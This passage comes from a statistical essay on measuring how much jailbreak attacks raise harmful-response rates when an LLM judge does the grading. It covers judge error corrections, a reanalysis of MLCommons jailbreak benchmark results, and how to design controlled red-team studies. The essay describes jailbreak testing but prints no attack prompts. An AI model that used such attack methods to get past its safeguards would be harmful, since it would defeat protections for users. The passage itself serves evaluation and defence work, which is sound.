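In this example, PPI++ is about as precise as human labels on 128 prompts, so the judge is worth 28 extra labelled prompts. Even an unlimited supply of judged prompts would have a limited effect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies comparisons between two versions of an AI agent, gives the maximum multiplier for the number of labels as

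$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the correct one. For difference scores, ρ² is their reliability as we defined it earlier, 0.29 in this example. The multiplier is therefore 1.41, and 100 labelled prompts could never be worth more than 141. So although low reliability doesn't prevent a precise average, it limits how much human labelling a judge can save.

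*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also shows why judges save less labeling in paired comparisons than in estimates of a single rate. If the true outcomes are equally variable in the two conditions, and the judge's errors are equally variable and uncorrelated, the gain for the difference is the gain for a single rate multiplied by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the true outcomes. If *r* is 0.5, a judge equivalent to 60% more labels for a single rate is equivalent to only 30% more for the difference. Errors shared by the two conditions cancel in the difference, which recovers some of the lost gain.

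PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone, because the tester has to estimate the weight from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, ρ must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2) to avoid this. With 100 labelled prompts the threshold is 0.10, well below the example's 0.54, but with 10 it is 0.35. Difference scores aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are approximate.

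#### Intervals that include the calibration error

A confidence interval for a corrected rate has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the test itself. Lee and colleagues build theirs from this variance for a single rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of judged responses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of truly safe and truly harmful responses in a separate calibration set. Leaving out the last two terms can make an interval much too narrow. In the 400-prompt example with separate calibration, the standard error would appear to be 3.4 points instead of 5.4.

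When harmful responses are rare, the middle term dominates, so the tester mainly needs to know the false positive rate. In an HIV testing example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid test, or 5.3%. After correction, the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the validation study, which had only 32 women without HIV and so gave a rough estimate of specificity. Uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate affects a baseline arm with few harmful responses in the same way.

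Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then using it to choose how many safe and harmful responses to label next. For the judge in the example, the best ratio under their variance formula is about 16 safe responses to each harmful one in the baseline arm and 3.4 in the attacked arm. A random sample would already have ratios of about 19 and 4, so a more complicated design would improve on it little.

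### A shared calibration that reversed the result

James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* is the best demonstration on real data of what shared calibration can do, though it compares two models rather than two arms of a jailbreak test. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true value.

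A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The shared version of the Rogan-Gladen correction used labels for Qwen's answers only and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as a developer might do when a new model arrives and there's no budget for new labels. On biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives each estimate of that difference in percentage points, with its 95% interval:

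| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

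The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large when Mistral Large was the judge and 1.6 times as large when Gemma 4 31B was the judge. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the raw −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table.

Separate calibration removed the high-confidence wrong result, but only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right. The separately calibrated Rogan-Gladen estimates were still slightly negative, with intervals about 100 points wide, because the formula divides by J, which was close to zero. PPI++ overestimated the difference by 8 to 10 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

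Fiedler attributes the overshoot to poor judging. I doubt this is the main cause, because a poor judge should make PPI++ rely more on the human-style reference labels, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. An unrepresentative calibration set seems more likely. Both judges and both label budgets used the same random split of the questions, so the three missed intervals aren't independent failures.

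The results on mathematics were milder. The two models were practically tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but the judges alone gave −4.6 and −3.8, and shared calibration gave −8.9 and −5.7. All four intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave about −1, and its intervals included the true difference. These results were more worrying in one way, because the usual warning sign, a difference in J between the two models, was missing. The intervals for that difference included zero for both judges.

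Raw estimates can also be right by luck. On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B's raw verdicts gave the true difference of 1.2 points because the judge understated both models' accuracy by similar amounts. Mistral Large's raw estimate on the same questions was 9.3 points, and shared calibration raised it to 20.8.

#### Why the result applies to two arms

Fiedler's derivation starts from two sets of responses to the same questions, a judge that grades both, and the equation for *p* at the beginning of this section. It doesn't depend on different models having written the responses, so we can replace one model with the baseline arm and the other with the attacked arm. Fiedler's formula for the bias then becomes the one given earlier for baseline error rates applied to both arms.

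The size of this bias doesn't apply to jailbreak tests. These models answered more than 70% of the biology questions correctly, so differences in the judge's sensitivity mattered most, whereas false positives usually matter more in jailbreak tests. Two arms from the same model might also be easier to grade consistently than two different models, but an attack may change the form of a response more than switching models does. The only way to find out how consistently the judge grades the two arms is to label responses from both.

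Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting a shared correction. That is useful but not sufficient, as both the mathematics results and an example from Chouldechova and colleagues show. In the example, two models are equally harmful and the judge's J is 0.6 for both, but dividing by 0.6 turns a false 14-point gap into a false 23-point gap. A tester should compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately between the models.

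### When correction is worse than none

When the attack does nothing and the judge's errors create an uplift, a shared correction always makes the estimate worse. With a J of 0.75, it turns a false uplift of 10 points into 13. When the attack does work, imperfect judging shrinks the real effect in the raw uplift and extra false positives under attack add to it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Dividing by J removes only the shrinkage.

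A small differential error can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the raw uplift. In the 400-prompt example, this happens once the false positive rate rises by just over 2 points under attack, if the correction uses the baseline error rates. In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared calibration gave more biased estimates and less reliable intervals than the uncorrected verdicts.

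If the judge instead misses more harm under attack, so that its errors lower the attacked rate, dividing by the baseline J still improves the expected estimate as long as the expected raw uplift is positive.

Even a correction with the right error rates can increase the total error if there are too few labels. With equal errors, the judge's raw uplift in the example is off by 3.75 points on average and has a standard error of 2.6, for a typical total error of 4.6 points. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction has no large-sample bias, but with 100 labelled prompts its standard error is 5.4 points, and it needs about 130 before it is more accurate than the raw figure. This isn't a good argument for reporting the raw figure, because with 100 labelled prompts PPI++ or the human labels alone would be more accurate than either.

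A small J makes these problems worse because the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies every leftover error by ten. Noise can also push a corrected rate below zero. For example, if the judge flags 8% of baseline responses, the estimated false positive rate is 10%, and J is 0.75, the corrected rate is −2.7%. It makes sense to report a single negative rate as zero, but the uplift calculation should use the negative value, because rounding negative baseline rates up to zero before subtracting understates the uplift on average.

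Finally, no formula can correct much when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, argues that a flag rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is slightly too strong. If a judge with a known sensitivity of 0.2 flags none of 400 independent responses, a true harmful rate of 5% is unlikely, because it would produce at least one flag 98% of the time. But this calculation works only if the judge catches a fifth of the harmful responses in that arm, and zero flags could also mean that it catches none of them.

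## Checking a published benchmark: the MLCommons Resilience Gap

The Resilience Gap is a useful real case for these methods. Its developers used one judge throughout and published the judge's results for both arms, along with one pair of estimated error rates, so we can check whether those rates are consistent with the results.

### What the first release found

Goel and colleagues published version 0.5 of the benchmark in October 2025. They sent 1,200 base prompts in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight language models. They then applied every attack, at least 19 in all, to every prompt and tested the same models again. A single language model judged the responses to both the base and attacked prompts. It always received the base prompt with the response, even when the target model had received an attacked version.

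On average, the share of responses judged safe fell from 79.89% at baseline to 60.07% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 19.8 percentage points. Each model also received a grade for each arm, on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 of the 39 models dropped one grade, 6 dropped two, and 4 kept their baseline grade.

Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. With 1,200 prompts, a single model's baseline rate has a standard error of only about 1.2 points.

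### The judge's stated error rates

To choose a judge, Goel and colleagues put a labelled set of 921 items through all the attack techniques and compared five candidates. The last column below follows from their two error rates:

| Candidate | Harmful responses judged safe | Safe responses judged harmful | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator 1 (chosen)** | 17.1% | 29.7% | 0.532 |
| Evaluator 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.139 |
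| Evaluator 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 0.127 |
| Evaluator 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 0.485 |
| Evaluator 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 0.445 |

MLCommons chose the candidate evaluator with the highest J and considered missing a harmful response worse than flagging a safe one. That priority is sensible for a safety filter but less obviously right for measuring uplift, where false positives usually matter more. Evaluator 4 had a J nearly as high, with less than half the false positive rate.

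### A harmful rate below zero

Goel and colleagues did not correct their results for judge error. The calculation below is therefore not theirs. It applies the Rogan-Gladen formula from the previous section to their published figures:

| | Baseline | Attacked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful | 20.11% | 39.93% | 19.8 |
| After correction | −18.0% | 19.2% | 37.3 |

A harmful rate of −18% is impossible. A judge that flags 29.7% of safe responses and a larger share of harmful ones should flag at least 29.7% of any large set. This judge flagged only 20.11% of the baseline responses, so its false positive rate there can't have been above 20.11%. The baseline flagged rate was below 29.7% in all 12 hazard categories except sexual content.

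The mismatch is worse for some models. On the results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a Very Good grade means the judge flagged at most 7.7% of responses, and a Good grade means at most 23.1%. Three models were Very Good at baseline, so the judge's false positive rate on their baseline responses was at most about a quarter of the stated rate. Under attack, no model stayed above Good and only one of the three fell two grades, so the other two must have been Good. The judge therefore flagged at most 23.1% of those two models' attacked responses, and the stated rate can't have held for them either at baseline or under attack.

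Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 29.7% and 20.1%. If the 921 items were independent, fewer than about 90 of them would have to be safe for the 95% interval around 29.7% to reach down to 20.1%. Related items would make the estimate less precise, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

### Two explanations with opposite consequences

#### The judge is worse under attack

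The labelled set came from attacked prompts, so the published error rates may apply only to the attacked arm. Responses to prompts without an attack may be easier to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of other judges changes with the attack and the target model.

The benchmark's smaller image track, where the judge was the same model with different instructions, provides some weak evidence for this. Goel and colleagues validated that version of the judge on plain prompts only and found that it missed 5.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones. But the image prompts followed two fixed templates with a simple rule for what counted as unsafe, so the responses were probably easier to judge anyway.

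Suppose the stated rates are correct on average for the attacked arm, where the true harmful rate would then be 19.2%. Suppose also that the judge catches 82.9% of harmful responses in both arms. The true uplift then depends on the unknown false positive rate at baseline:

| False positive rate at baseline | True harmful rate at baseline | True uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1% | 0% | 19 |
| 15% | 8% | 12 |
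| 10% | 14% | 5 |
| 5% | 19% | 0 |
| 0% | 24% | −5 |

If this explanation is right, the largest possible uplift is slightly less than the published gap of 19.8 points, and the true uplift could be close to zero.

Differential error alone could also produce a substantial gap. If every response in both arms were safe, a false positive rate of 29.7% under attack and at most 20.1% at baseline would still produce a gap of at least 9.6 points, about half the published one. This scenario is hypothetical. The judge actually flagged 39.9% of attacked responses, so if 29.7% is the right false positive rate, many of them were harmful.

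Some individual results are also hard to explain this way. Five models fell from Good to Poor, which means the judge flagged at most 23.1% of their responses at baseline and at least 46.3% under attack. For false positives alone to cause those drops, the false positive rate would have to rise by at least 23 points on those models. I think the attacks probably had a real effect on at least some models, but the size of the average effect is much less certain.

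#### The validation set was unusually hard

The 921 items may have contained more borderline responses than the benchmark did, in which case the judge would be more accurate in both arms than its stated rates imply. If its false positive rate were between 0 and 20.1% and equal in both arms, its errors would make the attacks' effect look smaller than it is. With the same sensitivity as before, the true uplift would be between 24 and 32 points.

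So one explanation implies that the published gap is too large, and the other that it is too small. Both could be partly true, and the 2025 figures aren't enough to determine which matters more.

### The 2026 release has a bigger mismatch

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0, with a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published version 0.7, which it described as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by how they work and reports no model results. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues explain that the results couldn't support strong or stable claims about robustness without an attack-by-attack analysis of the judge's reliability.

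*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, tested eight named open-weight models on 264 base prompts and reports results from 11 attacks. The average rate of responses judged harmful rose from 11.08% on the base prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones had negative gaps.

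The new judge is a group of models that first look for a refusal, then decode the response if necessary, and finally score separately whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. In validation, this judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, for a J of 0.457. This is lower than the 2025 judge's J, but the two validation sets were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the new judge is worse.

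The same recalculation now fails in both arms:

| | Baseline | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful | 11.08% | 18.65% |
| After correction | −59% | −42% |

The mismatch is largest in the violent crimes category. Eight models each answered 24 prompts, giving 192 baseline responses, and the published rate of 1.56% means the judge flagged 3 of them. At a false positive rate of 37.9%, it should have flagged about 73 even if every response was safe.

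A difference between the arms can't fully explain the mismatch, because the stated rates don't fit the attacked arm either. The validation responses must have differed from the benchmark responses in some way that affected the judge's error rates. The validation set contained 859 responses from 15 base prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, and none from two of the attacks that MLCommons added later. A difference in the share of refusals may account for much of the mismatch. The judge's first stage is meant to pass clear refusals, so false alarms should be rarer in a set with many refusals than in one with many borderline answers.

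This makes an unusually hard validation set a more plausible explanation for the 2025 mismatch too. But the judge's errors could still have been unequal in the two arms because of how MLCommons chose the 2026 prompts. It ran about 12,000 plain prompts through 12 models, used the benchmark's own judge to label the responses, and kept only prompts for which the judge had flagged responses from at least two models. Among those, it favoured the prompts with the most responses judged safe, before two people made the final choice. This procedure would tend to remove any prompts that repeatedly trigger false alarms in plain form, but would be less likely to remove those that trigger false alarms only under attack.

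A higher false positive rate under attack would also affect how we read the results by category. Baseline rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31%, but attacked rates ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%. Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons had the lowest baseline rates and the largest gaps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that this is because models refuse these requests most often in plain form, which leaves more refusals for an attack to bypass. That may be right, but false positives could produce the same pattern. If attacks caused a similar number of them in every category, the attacked rates would be close together, and the categories with the lowest baselines would have the largest gaps.

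### Movement in both directions

For each attack, Goel and colleagues also propose counting how many responses change from safe to harmful and how many from harmful to safe. They suggest that more changes in both directions indicate that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are more independent. They do not report these counts, and the proposed interpretation has a problem.

Judge noise produces the same pattern. When both responses to a prompt are safe, a false positive rate of 29.7% in each arm would create a false flip about 42% of the time, if the errors are independent. The false positive rate in the baseline arm can be at most 20.1%, but using that value reduces the false flip rate only to 38%.

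Now suppose that the judge is perfect and a model's baseline and attacked labels are independent. At the benchmark's average flagged rates, 44% of pairs would change label. A count of label changes could hardly distinguish this case from one in which the model always responded safely and judge noise caused every change. Random variation in the model's own responses would add still more label changes.

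The design also counts some of these errors more than once, because it compares a model's label for every attacked version of a prompt with the same baseline label. If the model responded safely to 19 attacked versions, one wrongly flagged baseline response would produce about 13 false downward flips at the stated false positive rate.

Averaging over 1,200 prompts makes this less serious for the overall gap. But the 2026 release has only 264 prompts, so a model with the average baseline rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points on that rate, however many attacks the testers add. That is large compared with the 3.3-point gap reported for GPT-OSS 120B, although pairing may cancel some of it.

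### The developers' defence

Goel and colleagues call version 0.5 a draft, meant to test the method and not to rank models. MLCommons says in its FAQ that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. These caveats are a fair response to anyone who uses the results to choose between two models. But Goel and colleagues also say that the results "clearly illustrate the impact of jailbreak techniques on safety", and they suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap before they release a model. Both the claim and the suggestion depend on the gap measuring the attacks' effect, and the benchmark's draft status doesn't make that more likely.

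They also report that the judge was stable across repeated runs, but give no figure. A stable judge can still repeat its mistakes, and the stated error rates show that this judge made many.

Their most substantial argument is that relative grading should compensate for noise in the judge, because a model's grade depends on its flagged rate divided by that of a reference model. Division would cancel an error that multiplied both rates by the same amount, but false positives add roughly the same amount to both rates, which makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose the reference model's true rate of harmful responses is 2% and another model's is 6%. The second model's rate is three times as high, so it should get a Poor. With a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 15%, the judge would flag about 16% and 19% of their responses. The ratio is only 1.17, so the second model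 gets a Good.

Relative grading also does not correct for a rise in false positives under attack, because the same cut-offs apply in both arms. The cut-offs imply that the judge flagged about 15.4% of the reference model's baseline responses. If the attacks added 9.6 percentage points of false positives and no harm, a model with that baseline rate would reach 25% and fall from Good to Fair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues more cautiously that relative grading should absorb part of the error that all models share, but that errors may differ across attacks, hazards, models and conditions and so may not cancel.

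Finally, Goel and colleagues did not name the models, so nobody could use the results to criticise a particular developer unfairly. But anonymity doesn't support the claim about the average, and version 1.0 now names the models. It still withholds each model's results by hazard category, partly because any margin of error would cover sampling variation but not the judge's mistakes. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to the overall Resilience Gap that MLCommons now publishes for each model.

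## Designing a study that can answer the question

A few hundred human labels from each arm would have helped a lot to show which explanation of the Resilience Gap was right. A tester can collect labels after a test ends, but most other safeguards have to be in place before it starts.

### Choose the claim first

Each of the three claims needs a different study:

- **A particular prompt flipped.** The tester needs many responses to each prompt and a human review of the flips. A hundred prompts may be plenty.
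- **The attack works on average.** The tester needs as many different prompts as possible, and human labels for a random sample from both arms.
- **Model A is more susceptible than model B.** The tester needs to send the same prompts and attacks to both models, and to label both arms of each. That means four sets of judge error rates.

Comparing two models also takes more precision than measuring uplift in one. In the 400-prompt example, the measured uplift has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it's significant if it exceeds about 5 points. If two models each have that standard error and their errors are independent, the gap between their uplifts must exceed about 7 points to be significant.

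Before collecting any responses, the tester should write down the claim, the cut-off for harm, the list of attacks and the rules for dropping prompts. Otherwise, a tester who finds no average effect can too easily present the upward flips as the result.

### Run the baseline twice

The first control is a second baseline run, with fresh responses and fresh verdicts. It shows how many flips occur with no attack.

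In the 400-prompt example, 380 baseline responses are safe and 20 are harmful. Suppose the target model's second response to each prompt deserves the same label as its first, and the judge's errors are independent. The expected number of flips between the two runs is

$$380\times2(0.10)(0.90)+20\times2(0.15)(0.85)\approx74$$

A total of 74 flips would mean about 37 in each direction. The comparison with the attacked arm had 78 upward flips and 33 downward ones, so nearly half as many upward flips would appear without any attack. Random variation in the model's responses would raise the figure of 74, and judge errors that repeat would lower it.

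The second baseline can't reveal differential error, because the judge has the same error rates on both baseline runs. Their average difference should therefore be zero however bad the judge is. If it clearly isn't zero, something else changed between the runs, such as the provider's version of the model. Mixing the requests from all the arms, instead of running one arm at a time, protects the main comparison from such changes.

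### Add a harmless rewording

An attack usually makes a prompt longer and changes its style, and either change could affect the response even without the part meant to defeat the model's training. The second control therefore rewrites each base prompt in harmless language of about the same length and style as the attacked version. If an attack surrounds the request with a long passage, the control could use a neutral passage of the same length.

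Suppose a model responds harmfully to 5% of the plain prompts, 9% of the reworded ones and 20% of those used in the attack. The attack prompts raise the rate by 15 percentage points over the plain ones, but ordinary rewording accounts for 4 of those points. A company deciding whether to release the model cares about all 15, while a researcher claiming to have found a new weakness can count only the other 11. The tester should report both the 15-point and the 11-point difference.

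Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher version of this control, which randomly changes the prompt on each try. This method is itself a published jailbreak, so it is a harder test for an attack than a polite paraphrase is.

It is hard to decide what counts as a harmless rewording. Beyer and colleagues point out that some relatively naive jailbreaks succeed just by changing the grammar or language of a request. If the control does something similar, subtracting it will hide part of the attack's real effect. Before anyone sees the model's responses, people should check that each rewording still asks for the same thing and adds no pressure to comply. Using several rewordings per prompt also helps, because a single one might succeed or fail by luck. Some attacks, such as those that encode the request, have no natural harmless equivalent.

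### Hide the arm from the judge

The judge should see only the base prompt and the response. It needs the base prompt to tell whether the response did what the attacker wanted. If it also sees the attack, the text that misled the target model may mislead the judge too.

The automated evaluators behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, score relevance separately for this reason. Human labellers followed a similar rule and marked a response as not jailbroken, even if it was dangerous, when the attack had distorted the request so much that the model helped with something else. A tester who wants to count all harmful output would need a different rule, applied to both arms.

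The judge should grade one response at a time, in random order. Showing both responses to a prompt together would encourage the judge to compare them, and grading the arms in separate batches would make it hard to separate the attack's effect from any drift in the judge or fatigue in human labellers. The judge should also see the full response, because a fixed length limit will cut off more text in the attacked arm if the attack makes answers longer.

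Even with these precautions, the style of a response can reveal which arm it came from. A response written as a story or in another language almost certainly came from the attacked arm. Even a judge that can't identify the arm may grade stories less accurately. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million responses and found that the attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25% for specific attacks, so at least one judge must have been wrong by at least half that amount.

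A simple test of the blinding is to have people, or a small classifier, guess which arm each response came from. If they are nearly always right, the study is blinded in name only. The tester could then rewrite all the responses in one plain style before grading. Rewriting can change the content, so people would need to check some of the rewrites against the originals.

### Divide the budget

A tester can spend money on more prompts, more responses to each prompt or more verdicts on each response. Let *n* be the number of prompts, *m* the number of responses per prompt in each arm, and *k* the number of verdicts per response. The variance of the average difference is

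$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{V_P}{n}+\frac{V_R}{nm}+\frac{V_J}{nmk}$$

*V*<sub>P</sub> is the variance of the attack's effect across prompts. *V*<sub>R</sub> is the chance variation between responses to the same prompt, and *V*<sub>J</sub> is the variation between verdicts on the same response. *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>J</sub> are each summed over the two arms. Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, but adding verdicts per response shrinks only the *V*<sub>J</sub> term.

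In the 400-prompt example, the three add up to 0.267, of which *V*<sub>J</sub> is 0.189. The example doesn't determine how the rest divides, so suppose *V*<sub>P</sub> is 0.027 and *V*<sub>R</sub> is 0.051. Suppose also that generating a response costs the same as grading it once, and that the budget covers 4,800 of these steps. Here are six ways to spend it, with standard errors in percentage points:

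| Prompts | Responses per prompt, each arm | Verdicts per response | Standard error, average uplift | Standard error, one prompt's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 49 |
| 600 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 400 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 120 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 24 | 50 | 1 | 3.6 | 7 |

The design in the first row estimates the average precisely but is almost useless for studying any single prompt. The last row gives useful estimates for 24 prompts, but its estimate of the average is poor. The first two designs estimate the average about equally well only because the example assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always repeated its mistakes on the same response, the extra verdicts would add no information, and the second row's standard error for the average would rise to 2.1 points.

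#### What published variance estimates show

The evidence on which source of noise is largest is mixed:

- *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that differences between a model's responses added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as reruns of its judges. It recommends paying for more responses before more verdicts. The benchmark collected only three sets of responses per model, so these ratios are rough.
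- Ayyagari found that the limited number of prompts caused most of the uncertainty in a leaderboard. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left 5 to 7 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models unresolved.
- *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed safety ratings from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Noise from repeating the same measurement contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average.

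The last result concerns the choice of judge, which the formula above leaves out. A study that uses only one judge can't show how different its result would have been with another, no matter how many prompts it includes.

A tester can spread the grading over several judges without collecting more verdicts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates through a panel of judges, which cut the variance of scores on a conversation benchmark by about 27% to 40% compared with picking a judge at random each time, at five verdicts per scenario. In a paired jailbreak test, the same judge should grade both responses to a prompt, because a strict judge in one arm and a lenient one in the other would create an apparent change. Rotation does not correct errors that the whole panel shares.

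Since these proportions vary so much, a small pilot is a better guide than any published figure. Fifty prompts with two responses per arm and two verdicts per response would be enough for a rough estimate. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of a single verdict is half the rate at which two verdicts on the same response disagree. If they disagree 18% of the time, the variance is 0.09.

#### How much repetition improves reliability

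The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of *m* repeated measurements from the reliability *r* of one:

$$r_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With the variances above, one response per arm measures a prompt's underlying change with a reliability of only 0.10. Reliability rises to 0.53 with ten responses per arm and reaches 0.80 with 36. The earlier figure of 0.29 was higher because it treated the correct label of each response as the true value, which ignores chance variation between responses.

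The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each measurement has new, independent errors. Suppose the tester instead regrades the same responses, and half of the judge's error variance repeats every time. The repeated half looks like a real difference between prompts, which raises the correlation between two gradings to 0.64. The formula then predicts a reliability of 0.95 for ten verdicts, but the true reliability is 0.43, and more regrading could not raise it above 0.45.

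For claims about single prompts, collecting the same number of verdicts for every response is also inefficient. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more verdicts to the responses whose scores vary most, which limits the largest error on any one response. A tester who also wants the average uplift should first average the verdicts for each response, so that a borderline response with twenty verdicts doesn't count twenty times.

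### How many prompts to use

Let *p*<sub>b</sub> and *p*<sub>c</sub> be the shares of prompts that the tester expects the judge to label as upward and downward flips. A more exact version of the earlier sample-size formula, again for McNemar's test with 80% power, is

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b+p_c}+0.84\sqrt{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b-p_c)^2}$$

For example, suppose 5% of prompts get harmful responses in both arms, another 5% flip upward, and none flip downward. With the noisy judge from the 400-prompt example, *p*<sub>b</sub> is about 0.126 and *p*<sub>c</sub> is 0.088, and the tester needs about 1,190 prompts. The table repeats the calculation for other uplifts:

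| True uplift | Perfect judge | Noisy judge, one verdict | Noisy judge, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 340 | 130 |
| 5 points | 155 | 1,190 | 380 |
| 2 points | 390 | 6,800 | 1,800 |

Most public jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. With a noisy judge, that is enough to detect a large effect, but not one of 5 points. Taking the majority of three verdicts would make a 5-point effect detectable, provided the errors in those verdicts are independent.

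These sample sizes are for independent prompts, so a study that tries several versions of each base prompt needs to multiply them by the design effect. Sample sizes from other kinds of test can't replace them. The 103 trials in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for instance, are for showing that a single success rate is above 75%.

### Divide the human labels between the arms

The tester also has to plan for human labels in both arms. Suppose the judge's false positive rate is about 10% in each arm. The tester then needs about 190 truly safe responses per arm to estimate the difference between the two rates to within 6 points with 95% confidence. In the 400-prompt example, that means labelling about 200 randomly chosen baseline responses and 240 randomly chosen attacked ones. Estimating the difference to within 10 points would take about 160 labels in total, and estimating it to within 2 points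 would take about 1,700 safe responses per arm.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence. If these were split evenly between the arms, they would measure the difference in the judge's false positive rates only to within about 13 points. That is enough to catch a judge that has stopped working, but a smaller error could still account for most of a typical uplift.

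Sensitivity is much harder to compare, because so few baseline responses are harmful. Measuring the difference in sensitivity to within 6 points would take about 270 harmful responses per arm, and finding that many in the baseline arm would mean labelling more than 5,000 random responses. Fortunately, with a baseline harmful rate of 5%, even a 20-point change in sensitivity would move the flagged rate by only 1 point.

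In theory, more labels should go to the arm where the judge is less accurate. In the earlier case, where the judge's sensitivity and specificity both fall to 0.75 under attack, the best split of 300 labels for correcting the average would be about 120 baseline responses and 180 attacked ones. But this lowers the standard error of the correction only to 4.5 points, from 4.6 with an equal split. An equal split is simpler, and it lets people label both responses to the same prompt, which the paired corrections need.

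#### When the judge's verdicts determine the sample

If the tester chooses responses for labelling partly by the judge's verdict, the error rates in the labelled sample need reweighting to estimate the rates across all responses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, FAR.AI drew 400 responses for the two more vulnerable models in its audit, about half of which its evaluator had flagged as jailbreaks. People confirmed 188 of the 194 flagged responses as jailbreaks and found another 58 among the 206 that the evaluator had passed. The evaluator therefore missed 58 of the 246 jailbreaks in the sample, an unweighted miss rate of 24%.

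But 24% would be the miss rate in the whole test only if the evaluator flagged about half of all responses there too. If it flagged 10%, the same shares would imply that it missed about 72% of the jailbreaks, because the passed responses would be a much larger group. Its false positive rate would be about 0.5%, lower than the published one. Weighting each group by its size, as in the calculation from Biroli's audit, corrects for this.

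### When the model resists nearly everything

Some recent models rarely give harmful responses even under attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If 1.4% of responses are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses will produce more false alarms than correct flags.

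Here is an invented test of such a model, with 2,000 prompts. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 2% in both arms:

| | Baseline | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 4 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 3 | 17 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 |

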